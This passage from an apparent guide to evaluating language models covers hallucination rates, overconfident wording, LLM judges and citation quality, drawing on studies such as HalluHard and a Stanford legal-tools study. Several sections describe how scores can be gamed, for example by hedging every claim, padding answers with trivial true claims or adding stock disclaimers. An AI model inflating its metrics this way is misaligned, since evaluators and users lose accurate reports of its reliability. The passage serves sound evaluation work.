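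An LLM judge may also mark a true claim as false because the fact is newer than its training data, as with a recent drug approval. This can be remedied by having the judge rely on dated documents instead of memory and answer "no evidence found" when the search turns up nothing. Fan and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by writing their medical questions from guidelines published before 2023. That makes the answers easier to check, but it leaves out the newest guidance, where a model's training is most likely to be out of date.

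Web search can make an outdated claim look supported, because old pages stay online. A checker could find many pages from before 2022 that support the overruled "undue burden" standard for abortion law. The checker needs to look for the latest authority and record the date of the search, so that a later change in the law doesn't make a correct answer look false.

### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to deal with several of these weaknesses. It has 950 starting questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues. A language model wrote the medical ones from published guidelines, such as those of the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. Experts in each field reviewed the questions. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Each prompt to the model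 being tested includes an instruction to cite sources in the text for factual claims.

The judge extracts claims that have a citation and searches the web for up to five rounds, stopping early if it has enough evidence. Unlike SAFE, it can open whole web pages and PDFs. It then checks whether the cited source exists and is correctly described, and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but claimed that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires answers that don't change over time.

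This method doesn't work for code. A checker that looks up a single function on the web may conclude that the function doesn't exist, even though the answer defined it a few lines earlier. For coding questions, the judge therefore reads the whole answer and marks it as hallucinated if it contains any invented package, import or function call.

These are the hallucination rates for the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the test, as percentages of claims for the first three subjects and of whole answers for coding:

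| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

Both companies have since released stronger models, so these figures are current only as of early 2026. Fan and colleagues' headline figure of about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search averages all four columns, so it mixes a share of claims with a share of answers.

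Claude's 86% in the medical column can include true statements, because a statement fails if the cited guideline doesn't contain it, and without web search the model had to cite guidelines from memory. With search, models are much better at finding a real document than at describing it correctly. On the research questions, where Fan and colleagues report faulty references and unsupported content separately, search cut Claude's faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, but its unsupported content only from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's unsupported content fell from 73.8% to 51.6%.

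On legal questions, search improved Claude's results but made GPT-5.2's slightly worse. Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, so more reasoning was not always better.

Hallucination rates tended to rise as the conversation went on, except in coding. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. An evaluator has to decide whether a repeated false citation counts as one error or several. Counting each repetition makes sense for measuring how much false material the user reads, but not for measuring how many separate falsehoods the model produced.

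Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller test of 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and some about real but obscure ones. Models often abstained on the invented items and guessed on the obscure ones. A test that asks only about invented court cases or drugs may therefore make a model look safer than it is.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students independently checked more than 120 claims from ten answers, which took about ten hours. The judge agreed with the students' consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE. Full documents seem to help, although the sample is small and all ten answers were about academic research. Agreement could be better or worse on a treatment guideline or a statute. The judge's errors also make the measured rate inaccurate, but an evaluator can partly correct for them.

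The judge checks at most five claims per answer to save money. This is fine for estimating an average rate but a poor way to tell whether a particular answer is safe. If the judge picked five of the eight paracetamol claims at random, it would miss the wrong dose three times in eight.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues studied early AI legal research tools, which search a legal database and pass the documents they find to a language model. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had claimed that it "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". To test such claims, the researchers wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered their plan in advance and reviewed the answers by hand.

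The study sorted the answers into three categories. An accurate answer is correct, responds to the question and has valid citations. An incomplete answer refuses, doesn't address the question, or makes correct claims without citing anything. A hallucinated answer contains a false or misattributed claim, so even the legally correct answer that cited *Miranda* falls into this worst category. This rule is strict but reasonable for a research tool, because a lawyer may copy the citation into a court filing.

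Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on about 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete, so fewer than a quarter were accurate. These two tools would look equally good if scored only on hallucination rate. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, the comparison model.

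These rates are old, and the companies have since had time to change both the models and the search systems. HalluHard reuses many of the same questions, but it tests general-purpose models, so it can't show whether Lexis or Westlaw has improved. Westlaw's 33% also isn't comparable to the 33.0% that Claude Opus 4.5 scored in law with web search, because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of claims. If a third of the claims in a set of answers are faulty, the share of answers with at least one faulty claim will usually be much higher than a third.

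### Real sources, overstated

Many hallucinations are exaggerated readings of real documents, though invented cases get the most attention. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM (a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents) a set of documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. The full collection had 300 documents, 145 of them legal. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to the details of particular court cases.

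Twelve of the 40 answers contained a hallucination. A few had made-up quotations, but the tools rarely invented people or figures. More often they added descriptions that the documents didn't support, such as saying that an article was "written for a general audience". They also stated opinions as facts, such as a senator's view that TikTok was dangerous.

A checker can easily miss this kind of error because the document exists, is about the right subject, and contains most of the same words. Hagar and colleagues suggest asking whether the document contains the argument or only mentions the topic, and who made the claim. The same questions work in medicine. If a trial report finds that a drug "may reduce" pain and the answer cites it as proof that the drug works, the right verdict is "credited to a source that doesn't contain it", even if a later trial proves the drug effective.

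Hagar and colleagues graded each error as mild (a questionable detail added to correct information), moderate (clearly false but plausible) or alarming (badly distorted or entirely made up). Half of the errors were moderate and 14% were alarming. In one of the alarming errors, ChatGPT described a ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the cited document never mentioned.

This scale measures how far a claim is from the truth, not how much harm it could do. The 6 g dose would probably count as moderate, because it is false but plausible. An entirely invented story about how paracetamol got its name would count as alarming, though it couldn't hurt anyone. For medical, legal and financial answers, severity should depend on what could happen to someone who acts on the claim.

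The study is too small to give reliable rates. One researcher marked all the answers, and the task was journalism on one topic. But the pattern fits HalluHard's much larger test, where unsupported content was far more common than faulty references.

### Claims, answers or serious errors

The last step is to choose what to divide by. Suppose two models each answer ten medical questions, with eight claims per answer. Model A gives the paracetamol answer above and nine answers with no errors. Model B cites the wrong source for one true claim in each of five answers and makes no other mistakes.

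| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated claims, out of 80 | 2 (2.5%) | 5 (6.25%) |
| Answers with at least one hallucination, out of 10 | 1 (10%) | 5 (50%) |
| Serious errors in 10 answers | 1 | 0 |

Model A looks better on the first two measures, but it is the only one that could put someone in hospital.

Dividing by claims also rewards padding. If the paracetamol answer had eight more true claims about the drug's history, its hallucination rate would fall from 25% to 12.5%, and the reader would still get the wrong dose. Dividing by answers has the opposite bias, because a longer answer has more chances to go wrong. If each claim has a probability *p* of being hallucinated, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one hallucination is:

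1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 2%, that is 15% for an answer with eight claims and 45% for one with thirty.

Hagar and colleagues found that errors cluster, so an answer with one error usually has several. ChatGPT and Gemini both hallucinated in 40% of their answers, but Gemini's faulty answers had four errors on average and ChatGPT's had 1.5. Overall, Gemini made 1.6 errors per answer and ChatGPT made 0.6, a large difference that doesn't show up in the share of faulty answers.

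Developers' own error rates can differ just as widely depending on whether they count claims or answers. According to Aigazine, a news site, OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking found errors in 0.8% of claims but major errors in 5.8% of answers. People could make the model look better or worse by choosing which figure to quote.

OpenAI now reports both measures. For its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI had an LLM judge with web access look for factual errors in answers to several sets of prompts, including one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI chose the prompts because they were likely to cause hallucinations, so the rates don't show how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in everyday use. The three fields also share one set, so a large improvement in medicine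 could hide a small one in finance. Neither measure accounts for severity, so a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong date.

When someone's health, liberty or savings depend on an answer, the number of serious errors per answer is the most useful of the three measures, because people act on whole answers and minor slips rarely hurt them. Its drawback is that serious errors may be too rare for a small test to find. If a model makes an average of one serious error per 100 answers, a test of 100 answers has about a 37% chance of finding none.

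## How to score unwarranted confidence

The paracetamol answer gave the wrong dose limit without hedging. If it had said "I think the limit is 6 g a day, but check the packet", the claim would be just as false, so the hallucination rate would not change. But the reader would be safer, because they would be prompted to check the packet, which gives the right limit.

Scoring overconfidence takes two measurements. A grader rates how sure each claim sounds, and a checker finds out whether the claim is right, or whether the evidence justifies that much certainty. A grader who sees only the wording can't tell whether "The company will certainly repay its debt" is overconfident, because that depends on the company's finances.

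It makes sense to compare a claim's wording with the truth when a document settles the claim. Graders can only compare a forecast's wording with the evidence. Nobody can check today whether a company will repay its debt next year, but an analyst can judge whether its accounts justify "certainly". Evidence is also the better standard for a single answer such as "You have pulled a muscle", which may be right by luck.

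### Rating how sure a claim sounds

The simplest method is to sort claims into a few groups by how certain they sound. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, three crowdworkers per language sorted GPT-4o's answers into weak, moderate and strong certainty. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.45 in English and 0.26 in Mandarin. They mostly agreed on which answers sounded weak, and disagreed most about whether an answer was moderate or strong.

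A scale from 0 to 100 can record finer differences in confidence, provided that raters interpret the wording the same way. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues had four language models answer trivia questions in wording that ranged from certainty to refusal. Five crowdworkers rated each of 10,000 sentences. They were instructed to give refusals 0, but some gave them 100, perhaps because they were rating how firmly the sentence refused.

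The researchers discarded ratings far from the average for each intended level of confidence, and kept only sentences with at least three ratings left. That left 1,622 of the 10,000 sentences, 988 of which expressed moderate confidence. The benchmark therefore contains the sentences whose confidence people rated most similarly, so a grader that does well on it may do worse on ordinary answers.

When Tao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate these sentences, its ratings were typically about 14 points off the human average. A much smaller model trained for the task was off by about 7 points, or about 9 when its training used no human ratings. A model that is off by 14 points can still distinguish "I'm certain" from "I'm guessing", but often can't distinguish "probably" from "I believe". People may not distinguish those two consistently either. Tao and colleagues say that a reader could reasonably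 take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% or 70%.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives full instructions for an LLM judge that scores how confident an answer sounds. The judge must rate only the tone and wording, and ignore anything it knows about the subject. A statement with no hedge scores near 100, as does a short, decisive answer, while a random guess scores near 0. "I don't know" also scores near 0, but a firm statement that the question lacks the necessary information scores near 100. This distinction is useful because an answer such as "The accounts you sent don't show when the debt falls due" expresses no doubt, and it deserves its high score if the accounts really don't show the date.

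A plain statement such as "The limit is 6 g" scores nearly 100, even though it contains no word like "definitely". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* reports that people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones. A grader who looks only for "definitely" and "certainly" would therefore miss most of the wording that readers trust.

Three small open-weight models rated each sentence three times under these instructions. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings collected by Tao and colleagues. The instructions included examples of hedges with human ratings from the same source, which probably raised the correlation. A high rank correlation also doesn't mean that the models' ratings match the human ones, because a judge that rated every sentence 20 points too high could still put them all in the right order.

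Averages hide disagreement between readers, so Yeh and colleagues fit a curve to all the ratings of a sentence. The curve is a Beta distribution, which two numbers, α and β, describe completely. The average rating is α ÷ (α + β), and the sum α + β is larger when the ratings are closer together. Once the truth is known, the method adds 1 to α if the claim was right or 1 to β if it was wrong, and measures how far the curve moves:

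divergence = (α + β) × KL(new curve ‖ old curve)

KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Two false claims can have the same average confidence rating, 80 out of 100, but different divergences. If readers largely agree on the first claim (α = 8, β = 2), its divergence is 1.80. If some readers think the second sounds certain and others think it sounds like a guess (α = 0.8, β = 0.2), its divergence is 0.90. The first claim gets the worse score because it sounds sure to nearly everyone. Most rubrics don't need this calculation, but it's worth keeping the individual ratings as well as their average.

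### Two overconfidence rates

Suppose an investor asks whether a company can repay its debt due next year, and the answer makes 20 claims about the company's cash, loans and earnings. A grader marks each claim as flat or hedged, and a checker compares it with the company's filings.

| Wording | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Hedged | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| All claims | 13 | 7 | 20 |

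Three of the 12 flat claims are wrong, so the overconfidence rate is 25%. Those three are 15% of all claims. The investor can use the 25% figure to judge how far to trust a flat claim, and the 15% figure to see how much of the answer is both wrong and stated flatly.

An overconfidence rate can be a share of all answers or of only the strongly worded ones, and the two are easy to confuse. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* describes its rate as a share of all responses but calculates it as a share of the strongly worded ones. By that calculation, GPT-4o, now an old model, had a rate of about 15% across five languages. A clinical study discussed below divides by all answers, so its percentages would be lower for the same behaviour.

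Hedging every claim would get around both rates. If the answer put "probably" in front of all 20 claims, the share of all claims that are flat and wrong would fall from 15% to zero, and the rate for flat claims would be undefined because there would be none. Seven claims would still be wrong, and the investor would no longer know which of the 20 to rely on.

More sophisticated measures only partly close the loophole. Expected calibration error groups claims by how sure they sound and compares that with how often they are right:

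calibration error = sum over groups of (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose readers take the flat claims to express 95% confidence and the hedged ones 50%. The original answer's calibration error is then 12/20 × |0.75 − 0.95| + 8/20 × |0.50 − 0.50| = 0.12. If every claim instead says "probably" and readers take that to mean 65%, the error falls to zero, because 13 of the 20 claims, or 65%, are right. But the wording no longer helps the investor tell right claims from wrong ones.

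Discrimination measures how well the confidence expressed in an answer helps a reader tell right claims from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly picked right claim sounds more confident than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. Tao and colleagues therefore report it alongside calibration error.

| Measure | Original answer | "Probably" on every claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 7 | 7 |
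| Flat and wrong, as a share of flat claims | 25% | No flat claims |
| Flat and wrong, as a share of all claims | 15% | 0% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.63 | 0.50 |

A simpler remedy in a rubric is to give a right claim less credit when it is hedged. For example, a right flat claim could score 1 point, a right hedged claim half a point and a wrong hedged claim nothing, while a wrong flat claim loses points. If the penalty for each wrong flat claim is 1 point, the original answer scores 9 + 2 − 3 = 8 and the fully hedged version scores 6.5. If the penalty is 3 points, the original scores 2 and the fully hedged version scores higher.

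That result is defensible. When a confident error does that much damage, an answer that gets a quarter of its flat claims wrong should have hedged those claims. An answer that hedged only the three wrong claims and kept the nine right ones flat would earn 11 points under either penalty.

### Useful hedges and stock disclaimers

Language models often end financial answers with a line such as "This is general information, not financial advice." The line may serve a legal purpose, but it applies equally to every claim in the answer and doesn't show the investor which ones are doubtful. Scorers can identify a stock disclaimer by checking whether it would fit unchanged into an answer about another company.

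A useful hedge identifies the claim in doubt, the reason for the doubt and, ideally, what would settle it. "The $400 million figure comes from last year's report, and the company may have refinanced since, so check the latest quarterly filing" does all three.

The line between a disclaimer and advice is less clear in medicine. "Please consult a doctor" is a stock disclaimer in most answers. But when a user asks about a swollen calf, "See a doctor today, because a scan can rule out a clot" is part of the advice, and a rubric should reward it.

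Hedges can also cover the wrong part of a sentence. "The company may struggle to repay the $400 million due next year" hedges the forecast but states the amount as fact. If the real amount is $900 million, a grader who rates the whole sentence as uncertain will miss a confident error. Graders should rate the amount and the forecast separately.

For the same reason, the grader should ignore stock disclaimers when rating the claims. Otherwise one line at the end could make the whole answer seem less confident, and a developer could improve a model's overconfidence score by adding that line to every answer. If answers need a disclaimer, perhaps because a regulator requires one, the rubric can score it under a separate criterion, but the disclaimer shouldn't earn points for expressing uncertainty.

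### When the question leaves out facts

Some answers are overconfident because the question doesn't contain enough information for anyone to be sure. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood et al., 2026) tried to test this with 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Five models each chose an option and reported their confidence as a number.

In one experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings to the questions, from a note that some details might be incomplete to an instruction to answer cautiously if uncertain. The warnings barely changed the models' confidence. GPT-5's average went from 81% to 80%, and GPT-4o's from 91% to 90%. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%. The clinical details and the right answers were the same as before, so a model that detected this had little reason to lower its confidence. The researchers, however,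 see the results as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

The other experiment removed the correct option and put in its place "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Abstained | Chose a wrong option | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.8% | 18.6% |
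| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.2% | 76.0% |

As shares of all 500 answers, GPT-4o's abstentions were twice as frequent as GPT-5's, and its confident errors were more than twice as frequent. About 69% of GPT-4o's wrong answers came with high confidence, compared with 23% of GPT-5's. GPT-4o therefore looks safer to an evaluator who counts abstentions, but counting confident errors reverses the ranking.

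This experiment doesn't quite test how models handle missing facts either, because the questions still included the patient's details and lacked only the correct option. A model could work out the correct diagnosis, fail to find it in the list and pick the nearest alternative. The ideal reply, "none of these", wasn't available, and "insufficient information" isn't strictly true. The models are also old and gave their confidence as numbers, so the study is weak evidence of how a current chatbot would word its advice.

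A closer test removes a detail that the answer depends on, as Sadi and colleagues did with mostly general-knowledge questions. A medical version could ask about a swollen calf twice, once with a scan that rules out a clot and once without the scan. A good model should be much less certain that the cause is a muscle strain when the scan is missing. If it words its answer with the same certainty both times, its confidence isn't based on the evidence.

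Before seeing any answers, the person writing the rubric should decide how much certainty the question supports. For example, someone who asks "Should I put my savings in this bond?" hasn't said when they will need the money, so a flat "yes" is overconfident even if the bond is a good one.

### Does the wording match the model's own confidence?

A model can also have an internal degree of confidence, which its wording may not reflect. Researchers estimate it from the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer, or by asking the same question many times and seeing how often the answer changes.

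Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used repeated questions. For each sentence in an answer, they counted how many of the new answers contradicted it:

internal confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ new answers)

They then averaged this figure over all the sentences in which a model used a particular hedge, such as "I think". The method allows for a model that uses hedges differently from people. If a model always said "perhaps" when it was 90% sure, its wording would still be informative to someone who had learned what it meant by "perhaps".

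Across 13 models and 11 sets of questions, hedges were an unreliable guide to a model's internal confidence. Within one set of questions, the average confidence associated with a hedge predicted GPT-5's internal confidence with a typical error of 0.11. On a different set the error rose to 0.26, so a hedge may not mean the same thing in medicine as in trivia. Different hedges also had similar averages, which makes it hard to infer a precise level of confidence from the wording.

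For 11 of the 13 models, the ranking of hedges from least to most confident stayed fairly stable between sets, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.68. But much of that stability came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Whether a model hedges at all seems to indicate more about its internal confidence than which hedge it uses.

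A model's numerical rating of its own confidence can look sensible on average and still be of little help in deciding whether to trust a particular answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 open-weight models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On classification tasks, the average correlation across questions between a model's ratings and the probabilities it assigned to its answers was only 0.135. The correlation was 0.48 when the ratings and probabilities were averaged over whole tasks, models and prompts.

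Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions reported higher confidence than their base models and were worse calibrated. Adding praise or criticism to a prompt could also raise the reported confidence without bringing it closer to the model's internal probabilities. Those probabilities are an imperfect standard, because a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

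The prompt can also greatly affect hedging. When Tao and colleagues told models to hedge if they were unsure on SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 4's discrimination rose from 0.62 to 0.82 and its calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.20. GPT-5 hardly improved, and its discrimination rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. An overconfidence score should therefore be reported with the prompt that produced it, and a comparison between two models is unfair if only one was told to hedge.

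A grader who sees only the text can't measure a model's internal confidence. Suppose two models both write "Adults can take up to 4 g a day." Over 20 further attempts, one gives 4 g every time, and the other gives 4 g eleven times and contradicts it nine times. Their internal confidence is 1.0 and 0.55 respectively, but the grader has to give them the same mark because their sentences are identical. It would be a mistake to report from such a test that a model "bluffed" or "knew it was wrong".

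For the person asking, it matters more that an answer's wording matches the truth than that it matches the model's internal confidence. A model that gave the 6 g limit on all 20 attempts would be expressing its internal confidence accurately, but the patient would still be in danger. Measuring internal confidence is more useful to a developer. If the model's confidence in a false claim is low, training it to express doubt could help, but a model that is consistently wrong needs better information.

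### Making errors cost more than "I don't know"

Even a model that judges its own chances well has to decide whether to answer, and right-or-wrong marking always favours a guess. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, their 2026 article in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues consider a different scheme. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is:

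*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × L

Answering is worthwhile only when this is above zero, which means when *p* is greater than a threshold *t*:

*t* = L ÷ (1 + L)

With L = 3, the threshold is 75%. A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain. At 80% it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
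|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

An evaluator can also work out the penalty from a confidence threshold. If a tax adviser shouldn't state a rule without being at least 95% sure, the penalty for a wrong answer should be 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 points.

The same article proposes an "open rubric", which states the penalty in the question. For example, a prompt could state that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that is 60% sure has no basis for deciding whether to answer, because answering raises its expected score when a wrong answer loses 1 point but lowers it when a wrong answer loses 3.

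A vaguer instruction may not be enough. In their earlier preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked an open-weight model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The instruction didn't specify how confident the model had to be, but the different answers suggest that its confidence was below any sensible threshold.

The formula also helps to interpret the clinical experiment with the missing options. GPT-5 chose a wrong option in 81% of cases, but its average reported confidence was only 69%. If the test didn't penalize a wrong option more than an abstention, it was reasonable to guess the most likely option. With a stated penalty of 3 points, a model that was 69% sure should have abstained, but we can't tell from this experiment whether GPT-5 would have.

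OpenAI argues in its summary of the preprint that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. That is true in principle, but a model must recognise its uncertainty, and the weak correlations found by Zhang and colleagues suggest that many models do this badly. A poor score under an open rubric could mean that a model misjudged its chances of being correct or that it ignored the penalty. Asking the same questions with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 would help to distinguish these causes. A model that ignores the penalty will abstain equally often at every level, while one that responds to it but misjudges its chances will abstain more often as the penalty rises and still make too many errors.

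Stating the penalty makes the test fairer, but people don't usually state one when they ask about a rash or a pension. A model that abstains sensibly when the prompt includes "a wrong answer loses 3" might still guess on an ordinary question. An evaluator who cares about everyday use should run the test with and without the stated penalty.

### From short questions to long advice

The basic principle also applies to long advice. Graders should penalize a confident error more than an admission of doubt, and set the penalty according to the harm. They can apply the threshold to each claim separately, with a high penalty for an error about a drug's dose and a low one for an error about its history.

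The scoring is harder to apply to advice. If every true claim earns a point, padding can offset a dangerous error. With L = 3, three obvious facts about paracetamol would cancel out the 6 g dose error. A rubric for advice should therefore give credit only for claims the person needs, and keep serious errors separate from the total.

A score of 0 for abstaining makes sense only when abstaining does no harm. "I don't know" is a harmless reply to a question about someone's birthday. But someone with a swollen calf and chest pain needs to be told to call an ambulance, and an answer that leaves this out could be as dangerous as a false one. An answer to that person can abstain on the diagnosis but still has to give the emergency signs.

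Thresholds for single claims also allow too many errors in a long answer. Suppose each of 20 claims has a 90% chance of being right, which just meets the threshold for L = 9. On average, two will be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one claim is wrong is 88%. For a 90% chance of no errors, each claim would need about a 99.5% chance of being right. It's more practical to require that level only for the few claims that could seriously hurt someone.

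Much professional advice has no answer key. "You would probably win this case" may be good advice even if the client loses. An expert has to judge whether the evidence supported "probably", which leaves more room for disagreement than an answer key would. If enough cases reach a verdict, an evaluator can also check whether clients won about as often as the wording implied.

### LLM judges and hedged answers

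These methods all assume that the grader doesn't mistake a hedge for an error. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this assumption on five LLM judges. The researchers used GPT-4o to add phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to existing answers without changing their content. The judges had a reference answer and only had to mark each response as correct or incorrect.

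Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in their original form but only 47.8% after hedges were added. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 92.7% to 73.7%, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%. On incorrect answers, hedges made most of the judges look more accurate, because a judge that penalizes hedges rejects more answers, whether or not they are correct.

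In another test, Llama-3-70B judged answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model and chose the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers only, the figure fell to 22.8%. A benchmark that uses a judge like this could rank a model that hedges when it should below a worse one that never hedges.

People marking short answers showed almost no such bias. They were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones, though the test was small, with 100 questions and nine people. The test also doesn't show that the whole fall from 58.6% to 22.8% was a mistake, because the human graders were checking correctness against a reference, while Llama-3-70B was choosing the better of two answers. Someone choosing between two right answers could reasonably prefer the one without a needless "I'm not sure".

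These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and larger models were generally less affected, so a 2026 judge may behave quite differently. An evaluator can test this by having the judge mark answers known to be right, then adding hedges and having it mark them again. The hedges should change the marks for confidence but not those for accuracy.

Having the judge score accuracy and confidence in separate passes also helps. For marking correctness, Yeh and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore wording that expresses confidence and to mark an abstention as "not attempted". For professional advice, the judge should ignore only hedges about the answerer's own certainty, such as "I think", and not wording that describes the evidence, such as "one small trial suggests". Changing the judge's instructions reduced the bias in the 2024 study but did not remove it, so an evaluator should repeat the check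 after changing the prompt.

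## How to score the use of primary sources

Readers can check a doubtful claim only if the answer shows them where to look. Counting citations isn't enough to score this, because a citation can be invented, irrelevant or out of date. It is better to ask five questions about each claim, in this order:

1. Does the claim have a source, if it needs one?
2. Does the source exist?
3. Does it support the claim?
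4. Is it the primary source, or otherwise a proper source for the subject?
5. Is it current and from the right jurisdiction?

The order saves work, because a "no" usually makes the later questions pointless. Nobody can check whether an invented judgment supports a claim.

### A legal answer with four citations

Suppose a tenant in England asks what happens if a landlord fails to put a deposit into an approved protection scheme. The model makes four claims and cites a source for each. The last case in the table is invented, but the other law is real.

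| Claim | Source cited | Exists | Supports the claim | Primary source that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord has 30 days to protect the deposit | Housing Act 2004, section 213 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A court can award one to three times the deposit | A letting agent's blog | Yes | Yes | No |
| You can claim after the tenancy ends | *Gladehurst Properties v Hashemi* (2011) | Yes | No | No |
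| Judges award more against professional landlords | *Pellow v Ashdown Lettings* (2019) | No | No | No |

The answer scores 4/4 for giving sources, 3/4 for giving sources that exist, 2/4 for giving sources that support the claims and 1/4 for giving primary sources that support them. It is clearer to divide every count by the number of claims that need a source than by the number of citations that passed the previous step, which would turn the last two scores into 2/3 and 1/2.

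The *Gladehurst* citation is the hardest to mark. The Court of Appeal decided the opposite in that case, and Parliament then changed the Act, so the claim is now true but the judgment doesn't support it. A grader who checked the claim with a general web search would pass the citation, so the grader has to open the judgment.

The fifth question could reduce the last score to zero. Citing the Housing Act passes for this tenant but would fail for a tenant in Glasgow, because Scotland has its own deposit regulations. The version matters too, because the limit in section 213 was 14 days until April 2012. The newest version isn't always the right one, since a question about a 2020 tax return depends on the rules for that year. The criterion should therefore name the relevant date.

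The first question, whether a claim has a source, requires a rule for which claims need one. A sensible rule is to require a source for any claim that the reader might act on and couldn't confirm from common knowledge. Advice such as "Ask your landlord which scheme holds the money" needs no citation. If the answer made two more uncited claims about the law, the scores would become 4/6 for giving a source, 3/6 for giving a source that exists, 2/6 for giving one that supports the claim, and 1/6 for giving a primary source that supports it.

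Without the first question, a model could get a perfect score for whether its references exist by rarely citing anything. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. The other two models always gave references, but the share they invented ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek. A single score would hide the difference between giving readers nothing to check and sending them to look for papers that don't exist.

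### What counts as a primary source

The primary source depends on the exact point at issue, as in these examples.

| Point at issue | Primary source | Acceptable second choice | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which treatment doctors recommend | Current clinical guideline | Health service page based on it | Clinic's marketing page |
| How well a drug worked in a trial | The trial report | Systematic review that includes the trial | News story about the trial |
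| A drug's maximum dose | Approved product information | National formulary | Health forum |
| What the law requires | Statute or regulation in force | Official guidance | Law firm's blog |
| What a court decided | The judgment | Law report or textbook | News story |
| A company's debt | Audited annual report or later filing | Regulator's data based on the filing | Stock tips site |
| A fund's charges | The fund's prospectus | Fund manager's fact sheet | Comparison site |

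"Primary" can cause confusion in medicine, where researchers use it for original studies and call a guideline a secondary source. But for a patient who asks which treatment to have, the guideline is usually more useful than any single trial because it draws on evidence from many trials. A rubric that requires only "a primary source" might reward an answer for citing one small, unrepresentative study.

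### CiteTrace

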